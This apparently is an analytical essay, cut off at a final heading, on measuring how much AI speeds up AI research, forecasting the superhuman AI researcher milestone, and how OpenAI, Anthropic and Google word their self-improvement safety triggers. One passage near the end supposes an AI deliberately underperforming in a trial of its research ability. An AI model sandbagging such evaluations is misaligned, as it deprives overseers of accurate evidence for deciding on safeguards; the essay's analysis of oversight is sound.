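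METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Readers are thus like Goldman's novice, who has to decide whether to trust an expert.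 It helps that METR takes no payment from Anthropic and that, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Anthropic's published estimates had stayed below a doubling. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research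 group says*).

Public data show a much steadier pace. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Both findings can be true, because Epoch AI's index tracks the best released model from any company, while METR measured one company that was partly catching up with its rivals, and counted models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. An outsider who relies on them may learn of an acceleration months late.

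### From overall pace to research ability

METR's figure of 1.9 has to be converted to get a progress multiplier, because a model's capabilities also depend on how much compute went into training it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the conversion. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units a year and compute still adds one, algorithms must add three, so the progress multiplier is 3. If compute used to contribute only half as much as algorithms, the multiplier is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. On Kokotajlo and Lifland's scale, this range is below even the multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder.

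She then estimates how much more work researchers must be doing. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a multiplier of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since each new improvement is harder to find than the last, she thinks the figure may now be about 10, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain employees report.

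The match is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on progress scaling with the square root of labour. The required increase in labour is 8 to 27 times if progress scales with the cube root, but only 3 to 5 times if it scales with labour to the power of two thirds. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is a claim about speed and doesn't show that anyone's ideas got better. Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes on its own, so the pace measures people and AI working together.

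### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which improves algorithms, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating when the company adds no people or chips. They show that it is if

(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. Suppose that 1% more research effort eventually yields 0.8% more efficient algorithms, 1% more capable AI yields 1.5% more research effort, and 1% more efficient algorithms yield 0.7% more capable AI. The product is 0.84, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 0.84%, then one of 0.71%, and so on toward zero. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the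 last.

Using Epoch AI's index, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, the condition requires research to become about seven times as productive every year, while their estimate implies 3.3 times. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

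Cotra's tenfold estimate doesn't clearly overturn this. The best score on the index rose by about 25 points from OpenAI's o1, in December 2024, to GPT-6 Astra. If AI gave researchers almost no help at the start of that period and tenfold help at the end, the gain averaged about 10% per point. But much of the help seems to have arrived in 2026, so the recent gain per point was probably higher and might exceed 15%.

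The pace of progress alone doesn't show whether AI self-improvement is sustaining itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a company can enter a self-amplifying phase before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid without one.

### Taking the people away

The progress multiplier compares progress with what it would be without AI. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. This test covers the whole job, including choosing problems, which contests like TasteVal leave out.

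Cotra also names three milestones. AI research reaches adequacy when AI systems can make any progress at all without people, parity when losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, and supremacy when research would go faster without people. With a multiplier of 2, losing the AI would halve the pace, so a company would be at parity only if losing the people cut it by less than half. She thought AI had probably not reached adequacy when she wrote the post. She expects nobody to notice when it does, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it.

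A company could run a small version of this test without dismissing its whole staff. It could take sixty research projects with measurable goals, such as training a small model to a fixed level of performance with less compute, and give each the same chips and three months. It would randomly assign twenty projects to people without AI, twenty to people with AI, and twenty to AI agents alone. Suppose the three groups improve efficiency by factors of 1.2, 1.44 and 1.3, respectively. The progress multiplier is then ln 1.44 / ln 1.2, or 2. Removing the people reduces progress by 1 − ln 1.3 / ln 1.44, or 28%, which falls just short of Cotra's mark but is past parity. If the logarithms of the efficiency gains on similar projects have a standard deviation of 0.1, the experiment would detect a 25% slowdown about 80% of the time.

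The closest existing experiment is METR's test of agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, but it covered only one problem, on a small budget. To make the test fairer, a company would have to give the agents a copy of its code on the first day and nothing later, because they would otherwise benefit from ideas that people elsewhere in the company keep adding to it. The company could let the agents choose their own projects within a broad aim, such as making the next model cheaper to train. People would still have to monitor the agents for safety, without giving them research advice.

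The group working without AI would be the hardest to run, because its members would be out of practice and would look slower than unaided researchers used to be. Cotra's definition doesn't need that group because it only compares people who have AI with AI alone, so a company could still run this part of the test after nobody remembers how to work unaided. Three months is short, though, and agents might run out of easy improvements soon afterwards. A trial long enough to rule that out would tie up chips that the company wants for its next model.

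## Forecasts that depend on the date of the milestone

Forecasters already predict the date of this milestone without such a trial. The AI 2027 scenario gives the month when the superhuman AI researcher arrives and bases the dates of later events on it.

### How one date leads to the next

Kokotajlo and Lifland start in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, a system that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer and much faster. For each step after that, they estimate how long people would need without AI help or more chips. They shorten this time using the progress multiplier, which rises as the systems get better.

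They think people would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. They also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already is one, so that the step takes no time. The multiplier starts at 5 and ends at 25. The next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, would take people 19 years, with an interval from 2.3 to 380, while the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. If the multiplier grows by a steady percentage as the work gets done, a step takes

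years = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

where H is the human-only time, a is the multiplier at the start and b is the multiplier at the end. The first step takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61, or 0.40 years, and the 15% chance of no delay pulls the median down to about 0.34. The second takes 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.30, or 0.30 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gives 0.3 years for both.

| Step | Median | 80% interval | Arrival at the end of the step |
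|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.3 years | 0 to 0.95 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.3 years | 0.04 to 56 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |

The upper end of 56 years for the second step doesn't fit with 2034, because the two steps together must take at least as long as the second one alone. About six years would fit, so 56 may be a misprint. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combined a few of its own forecasts and got longer medians of 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second.

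Each date is the previous date plus a duration, so an error in the first date shifts all the others. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2028, the superhuman researcher moves to about July 2028 and the superintelligent one to about November. Confirming a milestone late also shifts the later forecasts. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in July 2027, as forecast, but evaluators only confirm it in November. Anyone who counts from the confirmation will expect a superintelligent researcher around March 2028, although the model forecasts its arrival in November 2027.

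### Ability, evidence and agreement

A forecaster who writes "July 2027" could mean the month when a system first has the ability, the month when there is good enough evidence to show it, or the month when most people in the field accept it. The arithmetic in AI 2027 requires the first date, because research speeds up whether or not anyone has proved why. But a company will get less of the speed-up if it doesn't trust its system with important decisions.

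The response to METR's report on Anthropic shows that evidence and agreement can arrive at different times. Many forecasters moved their dates earlier after the report appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), complained that they should have done so months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. He has a point that those descriptions favored earlier dates, but the companies had an interest in the answer, so careful readers had good reason to discount them until an outsider had seen the data. Agreement can also come too early, for instance if people accept a claim like Altman's before there is evidence that others can check.

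When ability grows exponentially, the cost of a delay is easy to calculate:

lead at recognition = 2^(L/D)

where L is the delay and D is the doubling time. If the measured quantity doubles every 3 months and recognition comes 9 months late, the system is already 2³, or 8, times past the line. That is a long way on AI 2027's scale. Their informants put a company's best researcher 3.25 times above its median one at selecting experiments, so a superintelligent researcher, with a lead of twice as many doublings, would be 3.25², or about 10.6, times better than a superhuman one. On this one skill, nine months of delay would cover most of the distance between the two stages.

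The eightfold lead applies only to the compute multiplier, which has a doubling time of three months in TasteVal. The interval for that doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the lead after nine months could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to 39-fold. The quality of final results has a doubling time of 14.6 months, so on that measure a system nine months past the line is only about 1.5 times past it.

The arithmetic also leaves out the choice of problems. Suppose the value of research is the square root of the product of two skills, choosing problems and designing experiments. If skill at designing experiments grows eightfold in nine months and skill at choosing problems doesn't grow at all, the value of research grows only 2.8-fold.

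The fast trend may not last, either. It covers only about three doublings so far, and Jaffe and Sherburn think that progress may slow once it requires new ideas. They also think it could speed up, because AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste, and because skill at running many experiments at once, which TasteVal doesn't test, may be growing faster.

In one respect, fast growth makes the crossing easier to date. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier of 2.30 has an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, a range of 1.9 doublings. At three months per doubling, that uncertainty about ability adds less than six months of uncertainty about the date. At the earlier rate of 14 months per doubling, it would add more than two years. Fast growth also makes the choice of human standard matter less. If the best researcher at a large company is about 2.4 times better than TasteVal's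 expert baseline, using that person as the standard delays the crossing by less than four months at the faster rate.

### Who decides whether a forecast came true

A forecast also needs a rule for settling it, and the rule determines which date people are forecasting. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast future events, has a question about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, the system must hold a two-hour conversation without judges identifying it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on a large set of exam questions across many subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems typical of job interviews.

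Most of these tests would still work on a system far more capable than its judges, because the thresholds are fixed and the answers are known. For example, anyone can see whether the car is finished. The exception is the conversation, which rewards resemblance to a person, so a system much cleverer than people would have to hide its ability to pass the test. The bigger weakness is that none of the tests involves research. The question could stay open even after a superhuman AI researcher exists, if that system can't build the car. And because the rule requires a public announcement, a company could have such a system for months before the question closed.

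The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and practised forecasters predict, settles its question about artificial general intelligence by whether most members of its panel agree that it exists. An advantage of this rule is that panellists can take account of things nobody anticipated when the question was written, while named tests become outdated. But if the system were too capable for the panellists to judge directly, they would have to rely on indirect signs such as revenue, colleagues' opinions or the companies' own claims. They might vote years late, or too early if a company's presentation impressed them, so a forecast of the panel's date is partly a forecast of how reluctant the panellists are to change their minds.

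The rule could combine an experiment with a panel. An organiser could fix the experiment in advance, such as a randomised comparison of AI agents alone with people with access to AI, and ask the panel only whether the result met the stated threshold, so the panellists wouldn't need to understand the winning ideas.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, uses a definition that is harder to check than either. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Like Cotra's definition, this covers the whole job. But no company will ever face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer, and the company's own preference would depend on how well it had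 judged its system. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one happens, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

### Putting a measurement into the model

Forecasters have mostly guessed how fast AI research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn tried replacing one of those guesses in the AI Futures Model with TasteVal's result. In that model, the speed of progress after AI has automated coding depends heavily on how quickly taste grows as systems become generally more capable. Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 have taste doubling about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. If the index rises 14 points a year, the doubling time is four months instead of seven.

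The model is so sensitive to this number because of what its makers call a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and any number of them fit within 48 months. In practice some limit would stop this process first, but progress would still become extremely fast. If each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, this acceleration doesn't happen. A modest change in how fast taste grows can therefore change a simulation's outcome from one to the other.

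Replacing Kokotajlo's guess with TasteVal's estimate raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task, moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. The probability that it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these "naive extrapolations, not forecasts" and state what they assume:

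- For each point on Epoch AI's index, the compute multiplier grows as fast in real research at the leading companies as it does on TasteVal.
- The rate since December 2025 continues for as long as the model forecasts.
- The parts of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Everything else in the model follows Kokotajlo's settings of 16 August 2026, over 10,000 simulations.

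TasteVal's measurement is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's guess of 8, so a simulation that drew from the whole interval would probably have produced a smaller increase than the one from 51% to 88%.

Several studies bear on the third assumption. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested AI models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. AI models also scored below researchers in *IdeaTaste* and in the grading by Baig and colleagues. These results suggest that AI is worse at choosing what to do than at designing experiments for a given problem. But the assumption is about how fast AI gets better at choosing problems, and it could improve quickly from a low start. Testing this would require giving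 the same problem-choice test to several generations of models.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining improvement, where the estimated gain of 9% per index point fell short of the required 15%. They left research taste for later work. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental compute about 15% more effective per point (ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151). Progress then sustains itself if the return to researcher quality, which measures how much algorithms improve with better researchers, is above about 0.21. This assumes that AI directs every experiment, people get none of the research budget, and the original model hasn't already counted taste. Cunningham and colleagues put that return between 0.15 and 0.3.

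If a third of the budget still goes to people, the condition holds only in the upper half of that range, and it fails across the whole range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So the result describes a laboratory that has already automated its research, and it can't show that such a laboratory will exist soon.

According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought in May that an AI system able to train its own successor would probably arrive by the end of 2028, and gave 2027 a 30% chance. By October he considered 2027 more likely. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he based this partly on TasteVal and partly on AI's recent results in mathematics. Exame points out that TasteVal didn't test whether a model could build a successor.

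### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project published its next update on 10 November 2026, a month after TasteVal. Lifland and his co-authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason, and take from it a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. In August, the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then extrapolated in several ways:

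| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-ups that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

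The dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts. The last method also needs caution, because if fewer than 4% of simulations match the observation, a run of 10,000 leaves fewer than 400, all from an extreme of the model's distribution. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and haven't settled why. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

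Mowshowitz thinks the update goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the forecast date substantially.

The project's own dates have also moved a long way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier AI 2027 model had. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the medians were November 2027 and January 2030. April's change came partly from new measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought a fully automated coder would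 need to handle, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

### Forecasting without the label

One remedy is to forecast a quantity that somebody can measure, and to leave the argument about its meaning until later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, took a step in this direction by forecasting how much AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, so the time until it reaches a target is

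months = D × log₂((target − 1) / (current − 1))

where D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's medians are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20 for a fully automated coder. That requires log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. Raising the target to 32 adds only three and a half months. If the current speed-up is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound based on a METR experiment, it takes 44 months and the date moves to spring 2030. In this model, then, a better measurement of what AI does today would help far more than an agreed definition of the milestone.

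A forecast of a measured quantity can still mislead if companies train their models to do well on the measure, or if the measure stops reflecting useful work. But people who disagree about whether a system is "superhuman" can agree on whether the forecast was right.

Some decisions do depend on whether a system has already reached the milestone, and for those a forecaster can give the probability that it has. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance, and then a trial produces a result that is four times as likely if the system has reached the milestone as if it hasn't. Her odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, so the probability rises to 63%. When she forecasts later milestones, she can then assign a 63% probability that the step to a superintelligent researcher is already under way. If she instead waited for confirmation before starting the next step, she would in effect be using 0% until confirmation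 and 100% afterward. It would also help to publish a separate forecast of when a panel will agree that the milestone has been reached, because the gap between the two forecasts shows how long a delay she expects.

Forecasters can also date a milestone after the fact, as economists do with recessions. The committee that dates American business cycles announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. Evaluators could do the same for AI research by giving old models new tests. If a better test of problem choice appears in 2028, they could run it on Opus 5.5 and every model since to find the first that passes. Companies would have to keep the old models available, along with the software that ran them. The evaluators would also need scores from people who still do research without AI, and it would be sensible to collect those now.

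## Decisions triggered by the milestone

A company deciding this month whether to train its next model can't wait years to learn whether the milestone has been reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework listing abilities that could make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take once a model has them. All three include the ability to do AI research, because a system that improves its own successors could give them the other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared.

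### How the three companies word the trigger

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level when it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator, which appears before progress speeds up, is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. The lagging indicator, which appears only afterwards, is an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, with that pace sustained for several months.

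OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model rated High needs stronger security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, points out that the company hasn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

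Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic will consider one threshold crossed in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If the effective computing power behind models grew ninefold a year at that pace, it would have to grow 81-fold a year.

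Anthropic does not specify a fixed test. Its staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rival systems pose anyway.

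If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects and publish its findings for outside review, but it isn't obliged to stop. Its original 2023 policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic then committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. It now promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own systems are safe.

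Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. As evidence, Google accepts test results, expert assessments and its own experience of how much AI speeds up its research.

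An "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before releasing such a model or using it internally in a high-risk way, Google must make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. It can keep developing the model without one. Google also recommends security at level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, but it may accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate.

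### What anyone could check without grading the research

Some parts of these triggers would still work if no human could tell good AI research from brilliant AI research.

| Part of the trigger | Company | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman research-scientist agent | OpenAI | A definition, then a contest or a judge |
| A model generation in a fifth of the time | OpenAI | Dates and benchmark scores of internal models |
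| AI can replace all research staff | Anthropic | A trial of AI agents working without people |
| Progress at twice the old pace | Anthropic | Internal scores and an agreed baseline |
| AI caused the acceleration | Anthropic, Google | An estimate of progress without AI |
| AI can do any one team's work | Google | A trial with that team's projects |

OpenAI's leading indicator is the hardest to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI systems already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing these systems from a superhuman research scientist. Anthropic's and Google's replacement tests are easier to carry out, because a company can compare the measured progress of two groups without understanding either group's ideas.

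OpenAI's lagging indicator can be checked, but only late. If "several months" means three, then by the time it is met, the company will already have made progress that would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold can be met earlier, because its wording covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

The pace triggers, a doubling and a fivefold speed-up of overall progress, would probably be met before a superhuman AI researcher arrives. Ajeya Cotra's conversion, which counts algorithms and training compute equally, puts them at progress multipliers of 3 and 9. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. But if a shortage of chips kept the real multiplier far below 25, a superhuman researcher might set off neither trigger.

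Anthropic may be close to its threshold of 2, since METR estimates the company's pace at 1.9. But METR compared recent growth with years that may have been slow, while Anthropic compares it with the fastest long stretch it has seen, so the ratio may be lower by Anthropic's measure.

Anthropic has had to reword this threshold repeatedly. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant twice the progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant. Anthropic says the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

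### How sure to be before acting

A company will rarely be certain that a system has crossed such a line, so it needs a rule for acting on a suspicion. Suppose pausing to strengthen safeguards does 1 unit of harm, and continuing with a system that has crossed the line does 10 units of harm that the pause would prevent. A false alarm is then 1 unit worse than the right decision, and a miss is 9 units worse, because it does 10 units of harm but avoids the 1 unit from pausing.

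Let p be the probability that the system has crossed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Pausing is therefore the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss (not pausing after the system has crossed the milestone) is 9 times as bad as a false alarm (pausing before it has), the company should pause whenever the probability of a crossing is above 10%, even if the system has probably not crossed. The threshold would be 1% if a miss were 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two were equally bad.

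Suppose that before running a test, the company thinks there is a 5% chance that its AI has crossed the milestone. The test detects 90% of crossings but also gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where there was no crossing. An alarm raises the probability to 32%, so about two out of three alarms would be false, but the company should still act on every one. A clean result lowers the probability to 0.6%.

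OpenAI has already acted on a standard like this in cybersecurity. In August 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model later released as GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary, but by then the company had paused some training. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Such a suspicion is much easier to settle about cyber ability than about research ability, however, because evaluators can see whether a model has broken into a computer.

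### The case against acting early

Pausing can weaken a lab's competitive position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes the company's September pause as having "a real competitive cost". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Smaller precautions also use resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

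A pause also prevents less harm if competitors carry on. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dropping the unconditional promise, arguing that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. If a pause by one company prevents only half of the 10 units of harm in the example above, the loss from a miss is 4 units, and the probability at which a pause is worthwhile rises from 10% to 20%.

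Frequent false alarms may also make staff, customers and regulators stop believing later ones. If each false alarm adds a 10% chance that people will ignore a real one later, it does an extra 0.9 units of harm, a tenth of the harm from a miss. F rises to 1.9, and the company should wait until the probability reaches about 17%. These objections are reasons to act at 20% instead of 10%, but they don't justify waiting for proof unless pauses achieve almost nothing.

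People who disagree about pausing AI research often disagree about what a pause would achieve. Amodei, in his second essay on pacing AI development, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. He thinks the risks will become very small only after many years of slowdown, so a few weeks' pause by one American company would prevent little harm by itself. Its value, in his view, is that it might lead to an agreement.

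### Designing a better trigger

With a single threshold, a company may do very little when the probability that the milestone has been crossed is 9% and stop everything when it is 11%. Graded responses avoid this jump. Suppose logging every experiment has a burden of 0.02 units and prevents one unit of harm if the milestone has been crossed. Logging is then worthwhile above a 2% probability, far lower than the probability that would justify a pause. Google's framework is graded, with two research levels and a separate level for models that can evade basic oversight. Anthropic had two research levels in 2025, the lower of which was the ability to automate entry-level research. It now has one, but concedes that adding earlier, more easily measured levels may be sensible.

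OpenAI's November proposal would replace the argument about research ability with a series of numerical thresholds, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The main measure would be perplexity, which can be calculated without a judge and is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

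Perplexity is only loosely connected with research ability, though. Claude Opus 5.0 more than doubled its TasteVal score by thinking for longer, which doesn't change its perplexity on ordinary text. OpenAI does propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

A safety margin puts the alarm below the line. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer, which the company dropped in 2024 because it didn't think the science of evaluation could say how large a buffer should be. The size depends on how fast the measure grows and how often the company tests:

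alarm level = line / 2^(T/D)

where T is the time between tests and D is the doubling time. TasteVal's compute multiplier doubles every three months, so with a test every six months, the alarm has to sound at a quarter of the line. If the line is the best researcher at a large company, at roughly 2.4 times TasteVal's expert baseline, the alarm belongs at 0.6. Opus 5.0 had already passed that at medium effort. Monthly tests would allow an alarm at 1.9, which would give far fewer false alarms.

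Google's staff can test more often or adjust the alarm when progress is fast. When a model sets off the alarm, they may also move it if they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the line. That is sensible if the alarm was badly placed, but a company in a hurry could do it every time. Requiring an outsider to approve each move would make this harder.

Using several tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three independent tests each have a 70% chance of detecting the milestone when it has been reached and a 10% chance of a false alarm when it hasn't.

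| The company acts if | Crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test gives an alarm | 97% | 27% |
| At least two do | 78% | 3% |
| All three do | 34% | 0.1% |

With a 10% chance of a crossing, and a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting when at least two of the three tests raise an alarm has the lowest expected loss, at 0.22 units. The expected loss is 0.27 for acting on any alarm and 0.59 for waiting for all three. If the chance of a crossing rises to 30%, acting on any alarm becomes the best rule, at 0.26 units compared with 0.60 for the two-test rule. A company should therefore require fewer alarms before acting as the milestone approaches. These figures assume that the tests err independently. Real tests will be less independent, because a contest on small models and a forecasting test on small experiments could both miss a system whose advantage shows only at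 large scale.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. In 2024 Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds, so doubt counted in favour of caution. Under the current wording, the research threshold is met if the company determines that one of the two conditions holds, so doubt mostly counts against treating it as met. If Anthropic returned to the 2024 rule and nobody could grade the research, a developer might be unable to prove that its system is not superhuman, and the trigger would then stay on indefinitely. A trial in which AI agents work alone could help. If they make far less progress than people with AI, the system can't yet replace the staff, unless it is deliberately underperforming or the trial was badly run.

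A company can also slow down without deciding whether it has reached the milestone. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, and wants Congress to make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. Suppose a new model arrives every ten weeks and makes research 20% faster than the last one did. A two-week wait would slow research by about 3%, and a 60-day wait by about 14%. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, it covers the one that reaches the milestone even if nobody notices. But it slows research just as much when there is no danger, and even 60 days may be too short if the system is far more capable than its overseers.

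### When developers test themselves

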